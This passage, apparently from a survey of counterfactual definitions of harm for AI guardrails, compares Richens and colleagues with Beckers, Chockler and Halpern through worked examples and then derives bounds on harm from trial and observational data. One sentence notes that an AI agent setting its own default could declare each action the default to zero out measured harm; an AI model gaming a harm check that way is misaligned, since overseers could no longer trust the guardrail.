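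The argument holds for an agent that must choose between the two drugs, but it has a gap if the agent can also choose no treatment. Such an agent could rank no treatment above both drugs and so avoid harm in both environments. An objective that assigns 1 to the default action and 0 to every other action is factual and never strictly harmful, because the default does zero harm and no action can do less. Taken literally, the theorem is false for this objective. The exception has little practical use, because an agent that always takes the default never helps anyone.

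### Whether retraining would help

Richens and colleagues apply the fourth theorem to an assistant that manages Alice's health, trained with feedback from clinicians who penalise harmful treatments. The assistant appears safe and is widely deployed, but they conclude that it will choose needlessly harmful treatments in some shifted environment, even if it is retrained there.

The theorem establishes that such an environment exists, but not how likely the assistant is to encounter it. Richens and colleagues first fix the objective and then construct an environment in which it fails, without assigning probabilities to shifts. If new drugs usually harm people in ways that clinicians already recognise, a reward based on clinicians' feedback might work well for years. The theorem also sets no minimum for the excess harm, which could be tiny.

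The comparison also favours harm-penalised utility, which passes the test in every environment because its formula contains that environment's true SCM. After a shift, the harm-averse agent receives both the new SCM and the new outcome probabilities, while the agent with a factual objective receives only the probabilities. In the example above, the harm-averse agent chooses correctly because it is given the information that drug A's harm is 15% or that it is 35%.

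The agent would do no better if it had to learn this by retraining on records of contexts, actions and outcomes. The records from the two environments have the same distribution, so any procedure that turns records into a choice of drug must behave the same way in both. That includes fitting an SCM to the records and then maximising harm-penalised utility. The fitted model would contain a figure for drug A's harm, but that figure would come from the model's assumptions, as it did for aripiprazole. To avoid the more harmful drug reliably, the agent must calculate harm, but it also needs information about the mechanism beyond what outcome data contain.

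*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) shows more exactly which objectives an agent can learn from such data. It considers losses that may depend on all of a person's potential outcomes at once, and it assumes that treatment is as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics. The expected loss is then identifiable (it has the same value in every model that fits the data) if and only if the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome. The same condition determines whether the data are enough to compare two decision rules. A harm penalty is not additive, because it applies only if the patient dies with the drug and would have lived without it, which depends on both potential outcomes at once.

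Experimental data can show how often some counterfactual concerns arise. Koch and Imai give the example of a judge who can release an arrestee, impose supervision or detain the arrestee until trial, where detention always prevents a crime. The judge may want to avoid detaining people who would have committed no crime if released. That depends on a single potential outcome, so if judges had assigned these decisions at random, the released group would show how common such people are. The judge may also want to avoid releasing people who go on to commit a crime that supervision would have prevented. Nobody can observe the same arrestee both released and under supervision, so the data do not show how often this happens.

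When there are only two possible decisions, every additive loss ranks decision rules the same way as some ordinary loss that ignores counterfactuals, but with three or more, as in the judge's case, an additive loss can produce rankings that no ordinary loss reproduces. An agent can therefore learn some counterfactual preferences from data alone, but not the harm penalty. When the true SCM is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest replacing the harm with an upper bound calculated from trial data.

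## Robbers, a drowning soldier and a self-driving car: what harm is compared with

Calculating the harm of an action, or even an upper bound on it, requires first choosing what to compare the action with. For the two treatments and for aripiprazole, the natural comparison was no drug. In other cases, people can agree on the SCM and the utility function and still disagree about whether an action harmed anyone. Philosophers use such cases as objections to the counterfactual comparative account. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) begins with two problems that the philosopher Ben Bradley considers very serious: distinguishing harming people from merely failing to benefit them, and preemption, where one bad event prevents another. Bradley concludes that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

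### Golf clubs that Alice keeps

Alice thinks about giving Bob a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Let A = 1 if she gives him the clubs and A = 0 if she keeps them, and let Y = 1 if Bob has clubs. The whole model is

Y = A,

and Bob's utility is Y. If Alice had not kept the clubs, Bob would have had them, so a literal reading of the counterfactual comparative account implies that she harmed him. Most people would say that she only failed to benefit him.

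Richens and colleagues resolve the case through the default action. If the default is to keep the clubs, the formula compares Alice's action with itself, so the harm is zero. But suppose Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs. The equation and the utility function are the same, but the natural default is now to hand over the clubs, so the harm of keeping them is 1.

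The two treatments give a medical example. Suppose a patient dies without receiving either drug. If a passer-by with no duty of care chose not to help, the default is no treatment and the harm is zero. If a doctor ignored guidelines that required treatment 1, the default is treatment 1. Patients who die untreated are not robust, and 60% of them would have responded to treatment 1, so the doctor's omission has a harm of 0.6.

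A fixed default also removes a difficulty that Carlson, Johansson and Risberg describe in a reply to the philosopher Neil Feit. They argue that under the comparative account, an act that would harm someone can leave her much better off than an alternative that would benefit her. This is possible if what would have happened otherwise differs from act to act. With one default for all the acts and no uncertainty, a harmful act leaves her worse off than the default, and therefore worse off than any beneficial act would.

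Justin Klocksiem, who defends the comparative account, handles failures to benefit without relying on a default. He separates whether there is harm from whether an agent has done harm, so Alice need not have done harm even if there is some. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for his approach in *Doing Harm*.

### Two robbers

In the standard preemption case, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and if she had not, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Let A = 1 if Alice robs him, E = 1 if Eve does, and B = 1 if Bob still has his clubs. The equations are

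E = 1 − A,

B = 1 if A = 0 and E = 0, and B = 0 otherwise.

Bob's utility is B, and the default is that Alice does not rob him. Setting A to 0 makes E equal 1, so Bob still loses his clubs and the simple definition gives a harm of zero. Changing the default would not help, because Alice's only other option is to rob him, and comparing the robbery with itself also gives a harm of zero.

Richens and colleagues therefore introduce path-specific harm, which counts only the effects along causal paths that the modeller selects. Alice's action affects Bob directly, because she takes his clubs, and indirectly, because she stops Eve from taking them. To exclude the indirect path, the modeller uses the actual value, A = 1, in Eve's equation and the default value, A = 0, in Bob's. Eve then does nothing and Bob keeps his clubs, so the robbery has a direct harm of 1, although its total harm is zero.

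### A lesser injury that prevents a worse one

Two further stories show why the modeller cannot simply exclude indirect paths every time. In one, Bob has $2, and Alice steals $1 from him before Eve, a better thief, can steal both. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. With Eve present, both stories have the same equations:

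E = 1 − A,

Y = 1 if A = 1; Y = 0 if A = 0 and E = 1; Y = 2 if A = 0 and E = 0.

In the theft, Y is the money Bob has left. In the shooting, Y is 2 if he survives, 1 if he dies quickly and 0 if Eve tortures him to death. Utility is Y and the default is A = 0. The total harm of Alice's action is zero, because without it Y would have been 0 instead of 1. The direct harm is 1, because Y would have been 2 if Alice had not acted and Eve had still done nothing.

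Richens and colleagues judge that the thief harmed Bob and that the shooter, in the sense that matters morally, did not. They use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice fired to forestall Eve. The equations do not include her purpose, so no formula whose only inputs are the model, the utility function and the default action could distinguish the two cases. They accept that the shooting still has a direct harm of 1, and they hold that whether Alice harmed Bob depends on the kind of harm specified.

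### Default utility and actual causes

Other philosophers have turned to causal accounts of harm. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) states the basic idea, that an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off, and defends a version with a historical baseline, which compares the person with her own past. Elizabeth Harman's account involves no comparison and instead lists bad states, such as pain, disease, disability and death, that it is harmful to cause. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, although having the other half is hardly a bad state. Thomas Bontly's contrastive account requires that one event rather than another cause one state rather than another, and that the person be worse off in the state that occurs.

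Beckers and colleagues point out that these accounts rely on the word "cause" without defining it. They supply a definition from Halpern's work on actual causation, the study of which particular events caused which others. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes the definitions that Halpern developed with Pearl as the most influential, though it adds that some researchers no longer look for a single correct one. In the version used here, action a rather than a′ is an actual cause of outcome o rather than o′ if:

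- a and o both occurred;
- the outcome would have been o′ if the action had been a′ and some set of other variables had kept their actual values;
- a contains no superfluous part.

If the set of other variables is empty, this reduces to the but-for test. To get from causes to harm, Beckers and colleagues add a default utility d, the level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. The action harms her if it meets the first two of these conditions, and strictly harms her if it meets all three:

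- **H1:** the actual outcome has a utility below d.
- **H2:** the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than one with a higher utility.
- **H3:** under the same alternative, with no other variables fixed, she would have been at least as well off as she actually is.

Alice's robbery meets all three conditions if Bob could expect to keep his clubs, so that d = 1. His utility of 0 satisfies H1. H2 holds because Bob has his clubs if A is changed to 0 while E stays at its actual value of 0. H3 holds because changing A alone leaves Bob no better or worse off. The definition doesn't require anyone to select a path, because H2 allows any set of variables to stay fixed.

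If Alice declines to give Bob her clubs, H2 holds but H1 fails, because Bob had no reason to expect any clubs and so d is the utility of having none. Beckers and colleagues imagine a professional golfer who has bought his caddy a set of clubs at the start of every season. If he stops, d is the utility of having clubs, so he harms the caddy. They also say that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, but not in European countries where waiters don't expect tips.

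H1 alone would not be enough to establish harm. Some operations can give only temporary relief from a disease. The patient remains below a default of good health, but the surgeon has not harmed her, because no available alternative would have left her better off.

The theft and the shooting remain hard to distinguish. If d = 2, both count as harm but neither counts as strict harm, because Bob would have been worse off without Alice. To conclude that only the thief harmed him, the modeller must lower d to 1 for the shooting, perhaps because a man in Eve's power can expect nothing better than a quick death. The default utility then distinguishes the two cases, as the choice of paths does for Richens and colleagues.

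### The car that steers into a fence

Beckers and colleagues developed the definition with autonomous systems in mind, and their main example is a self-driving car. It detects a stationary car ahead on a highway and would hit it within 8 seconds. Under the manufacturer's standard, a driver needs 10 seconds to take control, so the software doesn't alert Bob, the driver, and steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured, but much less severely than he would have been in the collision.

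Let C = 1 if there is a stationary car and F = 1 if the software steers into the fence. FH and CH record whether the car hits the fence or the stationary car, and O is the outcome for Bob, which is also his utility:

F = C,

FH = F,

CH = 1 if C = 1 and FH = 0, and CH = 0 otherwise,

O is 0.5 if FH = 1, 0 if FH = 0 and CH = 1, and 1 if both FH and CH are 0.

Bob's utility is 0.5, below the default of 1 (no injury), so H1 holds. If the software had not steered into the fence and CH had stayed at 0, Bob would have escaped injury, so H2 holds. But if CH had been free to change, the car would have hit the stationary car and O would have been 0, so H3 fails. The software therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. The manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified because doing nothing would have been worse.

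Bob replies that the software could have alerted him, and that he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back. This adds a third action, F = 2, which leads to O = 1 if he is right about his driving. Compared with that action, steering into the fence meets all three conditions, so it strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer agree about the utilities and the default, but disagree about which actions belong in the model and what would have happened after an alert.

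Richens and colleagues' definition gives the same range of answers. If the default is doing nothing, the total harm is zero and the direct harm is 0.5. If the default is an alert, the total harm is 0.5, again under Bob's assumption about his driving.

### Degrees and probabilities of harm

H1 to H3 give only a yes or a no for a known situation. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues measure the amount of harm, relative to an alternative outcome o′ that meets the causal condition, as

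max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)},

where u is utility and o is the actual outcome. The harm of an action is the largest value that any alternative gives. In the car example it is min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5, or zero if one counts only strict harm and accepts the manufacturer's list of actions. The minimum ensures that nobody suffers harm by missing something that was impossible or beyond what she could expect. If a waiter expects $20 and the customer has only $5 in cash, a tip of $5 does no harm and a tip of $1 does $4 of harm.

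To handle uncertainty, one can average the harm over the possible situations, and the default utility d can then reverse a decision. Suppose a medication keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5), while surgery cures her (utility 1) with probability 0.9 and otherwise kills her (utility 0). If d = 1, the expected harm is 0.45 for the medication and 0.05 for surgery. (Beckers and colleagues' figures would be 0.5 and 0.1, which do not quite follow from their formula but give the same ranking.) If the patient has grown used to the medication and d = 0.5, the medication's expected harm falls to zero, while surgery's stays at 0.05. Minimising expected harm now means refusing surgery, even though surgery has the higher expected utility, 0.9 against 0.5.

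Beckers and colleagues see this as an advantage because they think nobody should have to risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is certain. But the decision would be the same even if surgery killed only one patient in a million, because any positive number is larger than zero.

They can avoid such results with a weighting function, which raises or lowers each probability before the calculation. In their example, a driverless car can travel at the speed limit, with a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident per trip, or at 80% of the limit, with half that risk. A quick arrival has a utility of 1, a slower one 0.9 and death −1,000,000. With d = 1, driving at the limit has an expected harm of about 0.5 and driving slowly about 0.1, yet most people prefer to drive at the limit. A function that turns a probability of one in two million into zero reduces the expected harm of driving at the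 limit to zero, which reproduces their preference.

But over a billion trips, the faster policy would kill about 500 more people. It is therefore doubtful that a guardrail should treat small probabilities the way people do. Beckers and colleagues themselves cite evidence that many Americans switched from flying to driving after the September 11, 2001, attacks, probably because they overestimated the risk of another attack, and that the switch caused a significant net increase in deaths. They leave policymakers to weigh how people treat probabilities against how they should.

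For policies that affect many people, they add up the individual harms and impose a penalty if the average harm in some identifiable group exceeds the overall average by more than a set amount. They also allow the default utility to be an interval instead of a single value, so that an outcome within it is neither a harm nor a benefit. If guests usually bring a child a birthday present worth $15 to $20, a cheaper one is a harm and a more expensive one is a benefit.

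### The drowning soldier

Richens and colleagues argue that an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful, so H1 and H2 cover too many actions. In their main counterexample, a soldier is drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. If the officer swims out (R = 1), one enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier. If he stays (R = 0), another will:

S1 = R,

S2 = 1 − R.

The soldier lives only if R = 1, S1 = 0 and S2 = 0. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

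Richens and colleagues say the officer did not harm the soldier, who would have died either way, and their formula gives zero harm with rescue as the default. Under the rival definition, we keep S1 at its actual value of 0 and change R to 1. The second sharpshooter no longer fires, and the soldier lives. The default utility must be higher than the utility of death, because otherwise the sharpshooter who killed the soldier would not have harmed him. H1 and H2 therefore hold for the officer. H3 also holds because a rescue attempt would have left the soldier no worse off, so the officer strictly harmed him.

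The example is also a problem for Richens and colleagues. Because S2 is always 1 − R, the soldier dies if R = 0 or S1 = 1. The two robbers example has the same equations, with Alice's robbery in place of the officer's decision to stay and Eve in place of the first sharpshooter. Yet Richens and colleagues exclude the indirect path for the robbers and include it for the officer, and they defend the difference by appealing to intuition. This supports an objection from Beckers and colleagues, who say that a free choice of paths lets the modeller tailor the result. They ask for a more principled way to choose. Richens and colleagues respond that researchers who estimate treatment effects also have to choose a baseline and, in some studies, a set of paths.

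Beckers and colleagues allow the default utility to depend on the context and expect people to disagree about it. That flexibility helps little here, because the officer and the second sharpshooter act in the same context, so the same default must apply to both.

Another counterexample from Richens and colleagues needs only the but-for test. Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob. Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to be harmful, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after it. But then Alice's decision also meets all three conditions, so failing to benefit Bob again counts as harming him. With a default action, the modeller can say that Alice would normally keep her clubs and that Eve would normally not rob anyone.

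A third case produces the opposite error. Bob has $1, Alice steals some money through his credit card, and a colleague gives him the same amount out of pity. Bob is back at $1, so if the default utility d is $1, H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless. To count the theft in full, d would have to be $1 plus the amount stolen, which is more than Bob ever had. Path-specific harm gives the right amount if the modeller excludes the colleague's response.

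### How hard the definitions are to compute

Searching through sets of variables also takes time. With 30 intermediate variables, there are about a billion sets for each alternative action. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action harms someone is DP-complete, so in the worst case the time required probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Richens and colleagues conclude that the definition is unusable for most machine learning models. They give the aripiprazole model as an example because its doses and outcomes vary continuously.

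That example is weak because the model has no intermediate variables, so there are no sets to search. For each patient, one would only need to compare the actual dose with the others, and a grid of a few dozen doses would give a close approximation.

Beckers and colleagues expect most models of harm to have few variables with few possible values, or enough symmetry to shorten the search. They add that the but-for test is often sufficient and much faster. Their answer is plausible for a model of one car accident but less reassuring for a large world model, where the but-for test would miss preemption, the problem that led them to go beyond that test.

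### Objections to a default action

Beckers and colleagues object that, under this definition, a default action can never be harmful. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, but if following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues respond that the default is only a standard of comparison, and using it doesn't imply moral approval. If the guidelines call for treatment 2 and the patient dies of the allergy, one can compare treatment 2 with no treatment, which gives a harm of 0.5.

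This answers the objection, but it makes the default depend on the question. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor's neglect of a patient with the care the guidelines call for, whereas they compare a drug given under the guidelines with no treatment.

Beckers and colleagues also object that if no treatment is the default, doctors who treat nobody harm nobody, and withholding treatment looks better than treatment 2. That follows if the only aim is to minimise harm, but under harm-penalised utility treatment 2 is better than no treatment unless the harm aversion λ is above 3. Beckers and colleagues instead set the default utility at that of a cured patient. With that default, 46% of untreated patients are harmed, because they die and at least one drug would have saved them (0.5 × 0.92). The figure is 16% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 2, so withholding treatment becomes the most harmful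 choice.

### Choosing the inputs for a guardrail

Both definitions require an SCM and the utility function of the person whom the action affects. The other inputs differ:

| Input | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of comparison | A default action or policy | A default utility, or an interval |
| Alternatives | The default only | Every action in the model |
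| Intermediate events | Causal paths that the modeller selects | Any set of events, fixed at their actual values |

The simple version of counterfactual harm requires a world model to supply the joint distribution of two potential outcomes, one under the proposed action and one under the default. The definition based on actual causes requires the joint distribution of the potential outcomes under all the actions. Path-specific harm and actual causation also require the model to include the events between action and outcome as separate variables with their own equations. A model that mapped Alice's action directly to Bob's loss would predict the same loss whether or not she robbed him, so a guardrail that used it could not detect that she had forestalled Eve.

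Neither group offers a general method for choosing the remaining inputs. Richens and colleagues leave the default action and the paths to the practitioner. Beckers and colleagues give no recipe for the default utility, and they describe a dispute that this choice would decide. In their example, a hospital uses software that detects brain tumours more accurately overall than doctors do, but the software misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a human diagnosis would probably have achieved. The hospital argues that using the software is the best policy and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes under that policy.

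A court can hear both sides of such a dispute afterwards, but a guardrail has to allow or block an action at once, so someone must choose the comparison before the guardrail is put into use. The self-driving car example suggests that the manufacturer should not choose it alone, since it can avoid a finding of strict harm by leaving the alert out of the model. An AI agent that could set its own default could avoid a finding of harm even more easily, by declaring each proposed action to be the default and so reducing the harm to zero. Regulators or professional bodies could set defaults for particular uses, much as clinical guidelines do for doctors.

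*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines causal and counterfactual harm relative to a baseline decision, but calculates both with the AI system's internal model. If that model is wrong about what the baseline would lead to, the estimate of harm can be wrong too, even if the baseline was chosen independently of the agent.

A fixed rule could determine what an action is compared with, so that nobody has to choose. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an action with another that performs worse on average, and counts an individual as harmed if she would have done better under that other action. For treatment 2 compared with no treatment, this gives the familiar 10%. But the rule never assigns harm to the action with the worst average, so leaving every patient untreated would again harm nobody. It also cannot compare treatments 1 and 2, because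 their survival rates are equal.

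## A randomised trial: how much harm the data can reveal

Once someone has chosen the default action and the utility function, the harm of a treatment is a number to estimate. If the default is no treatment and the utility is survival, the harm is the share of patients who would live without the drug and die with it. A randomised trial is the obvious place to look for that share. Real trials have a limited number of patients, some of whom drop out or skip doses. Suppose instead that a trial has unlimited patients who all follow instructions, so its results are exact, and that 50% survive without the drug and 80% survive with it.

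### From two survival rates to a range

Let h be the share of patients whom the drug harms. The two survival rates are totals in a table of potential outcomes, and h determines the other three cells:

| | Survives with the drug | Dies with the drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives without it | 50% − h | h | 50% |
| Dies without it | 30% + h | 20% − h | 50% |
| Total | 80% | 20% | 100% |

The trial reveals only the totals. No cell can be negative, so h is at least 0 and at most 20%. Every value in this range gives a valid table, so the trial cannot rule out any of them.

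If p0 is the survival rate without the drug and p1 the rate with it, the same reasoning gives

max{0, p0 − p1} ≤ h ≤ min{p0, 1 − p1}.

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. They are sharp, which means that for each bound, some model that fits the data has exactly that much harm. Recruiting more patients makes the estimates of the two survival rates more precise but does not bring the bounds closer together.

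Treatments 1 and 2 from the earlier example both fit this trial, with h = 0 and h = 10%. A trial that compared both drugs with no treatment would not help, because both drugs would give the same 80%.

The trial is even less informative about a patient who has already died after taking the drug. The probability that this patient would have lived without it is h/20%, which can be anything from zero to 100%. The trial therefore can't help a court decide whether the case meets the more-likely-than-not standard.

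Real trials can leave ranges just as wide. Taken at face value, the published percentages from the lung cancer trial mentioned earlier imply that pembrolizumab caused a severe adverse event in at least 1.4% and at most 34.2% of patients.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

These ranges reflect a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved. It concerns Pearl's three levels of association, intervention and counterfactuals. For almost every SCM, there is another SCM that matches it on every question at the lower levels but differs on some question at a higher level. Someone who had run every possible randomised experiment on a system, with unlimited subjects, would therefore still be unable to answer all counterfactual questions about it. Here "almost every" means that exceptions exist, but the chance of drawing one at random is zero.

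*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) works out the exceptions for harm. When everyone goes from no treatment to a drug, trial data identify the share harmed only if, in almost every group of people with the same recorded characteristics, at least one of the two options has the same outcome for everybody. For example, if nobody in a group dies with the drug, it harms nobody there. If everybody in a group would survive without the drug, every death with it counts as harm. In any other group, the bounds on the share harmed differ by the smallest of p0, 1 − p0, p1 and 1 − p1.

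The gap is widest when both rates are 50%. Kallus gives the example of a website that tests two versions of a page and finds that half the users shown each version click. Switching versions may affect nobody, or it may make half of all users start clicking and the other half stop.

The range for a particular treatment can still be narrow enough to act on, because the theorem does not specify how far apart the competing models are. The theorem also concerns what data can show without further assumptions, so researchers can try to narrow the range by dividing patients into groups, adding other kinds of data, or making assumptions.

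### Dividing patients into groups

Suppose that half of the patients have a mild form of the disease and half have a severe form. Researchers test two new drugs, C and D, and record survival separately for each group:

| | Mild cases | Severe cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival without a drug | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Survival with drug C | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Survival with drug D | 70% | 90% | 80% |
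| Harm of drug C | 0 | 0 to 10% | 0 to 5% |
| Harm of drug D | 20% to 30% | 0 to 10% | 10% to 20% |

The overall survival rates are the same as before, so ignoring the groups would give both drugs a range of 0 to 20%. Applying the bounds within each group and averaging the results gives 0 to 5% for drug C and 10% to 20% for drug D. Drug C can't harm any mild cases, because they all survive with it. Drug D lowers survival among mild cases by 20 percentage points, so it must harm at least 20% of them. The trial now shows that drug D is more harmful, but not exactly how harmful either drug is.

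Kallus proves that this method gives sharp bounds for any set of recorded characteristics. If p0(x) and p1(x) are the survival rates among people with characteristics x, the bounds are

average of max{0, p0(x) − p1(x)} ≤ h ≤ average of min{p0(x), 1 − p1(x)},

where the averages are over the whole population.

How much this helps depends on how well the characteristics predict outcomes. For treatments 1 and 2, the relevant hidden trait is robustness, and a perfect test for it would reveal harms of exactly 0 and 10%. If the test is instead correct for 90% of robust patients and 90% of the others, the formula above gives a harm of 0 to 7% for treatment 1 and 5% to 15% for treatment 2. These ranges overlap slightly, so the trial still cannot show which drug is more harmful. With a test that is correct 95% of the time, the ranges are 0 to 3.5% and 7.5% to 12.5%. The ranges stop overlapping at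 an accuracy of about 92%, which few medical predictors of survival reach.

Kallus shows the same dependence in a simulation with seven characteristics. When the characteristics do not help predict the outcome, the share harmed lies between 0 and 50%. As they become more predictive, both bounds move towards 25%.

He also applies the method to an experiment in France, in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private one. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Public counselling did slightly better on average than private counselling, so a government might reasonably switch everyone to it, especially if it were cheaper. The lower bound on the share of people harmed by that switch is zero without data on personal characteristics, but rises above zero when the characteristics recorded before the experiment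 are included. Its lower confidence limit is also above zero, so at least some people who would have found work through the private agency would remain unemployed under the public one. But the characteristics were not very informative and narrowed the range only somewhat.

That conclusion relies on a statistical model of how the effect varies with people's characteristics, and such models are often wrong. Kallus designed his estimator so that these errors make the range too wide, not too narrow. The lower bound adds up the average losses of the groups that do worse after the change. If the model wrongly includes a group that does better, that group's gain reduces the total and makes the estimated lower bound too low. The guarantee requires either the treatment probabilities or the model of average outcomes to be correct, and researchers know the treatment probabilities in a randomised trial.

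Even a lower bound well above zero does not show whom the change harmed. Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose average effect is negative, but some people in those groups may benefit, and some people in other groups may be harmed.

### Adding records of what people choose

A randomised trial assigns treatments, so it does not record what patients would have chosen for themselves. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) showed that combining the trial with observational data, which are records of people who made their own choices, can narrow the range.

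Suppose patients who are allergic to treatment 2 know this, perhaps because relatives reacted badly, and refuse the drug. Outside the trial, the other 80% of patients take it and all survive. Of the 20% who refuse, half are robust and recover. In total, 90% survive, more than in either arm of the trial.

Each of these survivors would survive under at least one of the two actions. The people who would do so are the 80% who, according to the trial, survive with the drug, plus the share h who survive only without it. Therefore 80% + h is at least 90%, so h is at least 10%.

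The records also give an upper bound on h. A patient who can survive only without the drug must either have refused it and lived or have taken it and died. In the records, 10% of patients did the first and none did the second, so h is at most 10%. Together, the trial and the records show that the harm is exactly 10%, which neither could show alone. With treatment 1, no pattern of choices could have produced a 90% survival rate, because the drug harms nobody and 20% of patients die with or without it.

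If s is the overall survival rate in the records, the general lower bound is

h ≥ max{0, p0 − p1, s − p1, p0 − s}.

The third term is the one used above, where patients choose well. The fourth applies when they choose badly. Anyone who would survive either way survives whatever they choose, so if s is below p0, the drug would kill some of those who would survive untreated. The upper bound also gains two terms. The first is the share of people who refuse the drug and live or take it and die, which includes everyone the drug would kill. The second comes from applying the same argument to the people the drug would save, who must either refuse it and die or take it and live.

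Researchers can derive such bounds with linear programming. Each of the four types of patient, one for each cell of the table of potential outcomes, may take the drug or refuse it, so there are eight unknown shares. The trial and the records supply equations that the shares must satisfy, and a computer finds the smallest and largest h consistent with those equations. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) notes that the bounds require no assumption about causal structure except that it be consistent with both sets of data, and tightens them using the parts of the causal diagram that researchers know. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) had already narrowed them with recorded characteristics.

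The records help only if people's choices are related to how they would respond. If patients outside the trial decided by tossing a coin, 65% would survive, and the range would still be 0 to 20%. So the same hidden influence on choices that makes observational data misleading on their own makes them useful alongside a trial. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) states the bounds under the condition that there is no such influence, but the records would then add no information to the trial.

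A more practical difficulty is that the trial and the records must describe the same population. If the patients outside the trial were already healthier, their 90% survival rate would not be evidence of harm. Hospitals rarely know whether the two populations match, and even a small difference matters because the 10% lower bound in the example comes entirely from the gap between 80% and 90%.

### Monotonicity

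Researchers can also narrow the range by making assumptions, most commonly monotonicity, which for survival means that the drug makes nobody worse off. Tian and Pearl show that, in a setting like this trial, monotonicity reduces the bounds to a single value, which here means that the drug saves exactly 30% of patients.

Assuming monotonicity is useful to a researcher who wants to measure benefit and has good reason to believe that the drug kills no one. It can't help measure harm, because it assumes there is none. Nor can the trial data show whether the assumption holds, since treatment 1 satisfies it, treatment 2 violates it, and both produce the same results.

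Data can refute the monotonicity assumption. Drug D violates it because it lowers survival among mild cases, and records showing that 90% of patients survive reveal that treatment 2 violates it too. But failing to refute the assumption does not confirm it. To confirm it, we would need the upper bound on harm to be zero, which trial data alone can show only if, in every group, nobody dies with the drug or nobody survives without it.

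Kawakami and Tian (2026) propose a weaker assumption, comonotonicity, in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*. If one person would do better than another without the treatment, that person would not do worse than the other with it. They consider this plausible when two treatments differ only in dose or in how people receive them. For a yes-or-no outcome, it implies that the treatment either harms nobody or helps nobody. The drug in the trial raises survival, so it must help somebody, and under this assumption the harm is again zero.

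Their other assumption reverses the order, so that people who would do better without the treatment do no better than others with it. An example is a remedial course that mainly helps weak students. In the trial, this assumption gives a harm of 20%. The two assumptions therefore lead to opposite ends of the range. Kawakami and Tian acknowledge that observed data generally cannot test either assumption, so researchers have to judge from what they know about the treatment.

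We could instead assume only that patients who would recover untreated are at least as likely to survive the drug as patients who would not. In the trial, 20% of all patients die with the drug, so at most 20% of those who would recover untreated die with it. They make up half of all patients, so the harm is at most 10%. This halves the range, but treatments 1 and 2 both still fit.

Maringgele (2025), in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, credits the economist Charles Manski with the general point that an estimate becomes less credible the more researchers narrow it by assumption. If they start with the weakest assumption and add others one at a time, they can at least see which one produces the conclusion. A guardrail that reports a 2% probability of harm should be able to list its assumptions in this way and show which of them produce that figure.

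### Outcomes with more than two values

For outcomes such as symptom scores or incomes, the share of people harmed and the average size of the harm are separate quantities. Kallus gives sharp bounds for the share. A theorem by Kawakami and Tian gives sharp bounds for the average size when outcomes are bounded. They do not discuss harm, but their theorem covers a class of functions that includes the shortfall max{0, Y0 − Y1}.

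In a trial with two groups of equal size, we can find the lowest and highest possible harm by ranking the patients in each group by outcome, pairing each treated patient with an untreated one, and averaging the shortfalls across all pairs. Pairing the best treated patient with the best untreated one, the second best with the second best, and so on gives the lowest possible harm. Pairing the best treated patient with the worst untreated one, the second best with the second worst, and so on gives the highest.

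If we assume roughly normal improvements and use the earlier rough figures for the aripiprazole trials (a standard deviation of 25 points and an average gain of 10.4), the expected harm can be anything from 0 to about 15.2 points. The earlier estimates of 0.005 and 9.5 points both lie in this wide range.

The share of patients who do worse on the drug can be anything from 0 to about 84%. The maximum occurs when most patients lose a little and the rest gain a lot. Average harm is largest under a different pairing, in which about 42% of patients do worse but many of them do much worse.

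These figures support Sawant and Stensrud's complaint in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) that counterfactual analyses of such outcomes tend to be uninformative unless researchers add strong assumptions that no experiment could test even in principle. Characteristics that predict improvement would narrow the ranges here too, but in psychiatry they would have to predict it much better than doctors usually can.

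Recent work has made the bounds narrower and easier to calculate. Earlier researchers derived bounds for several treatments and possible outcomes step by step, and these were wider than necessary. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) replaces them with explicit formulas that use trial and observational data. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves that the formulas are sharp for any number of treatments and outcomes, meaning that narrower bounds would require further assumptions or information.

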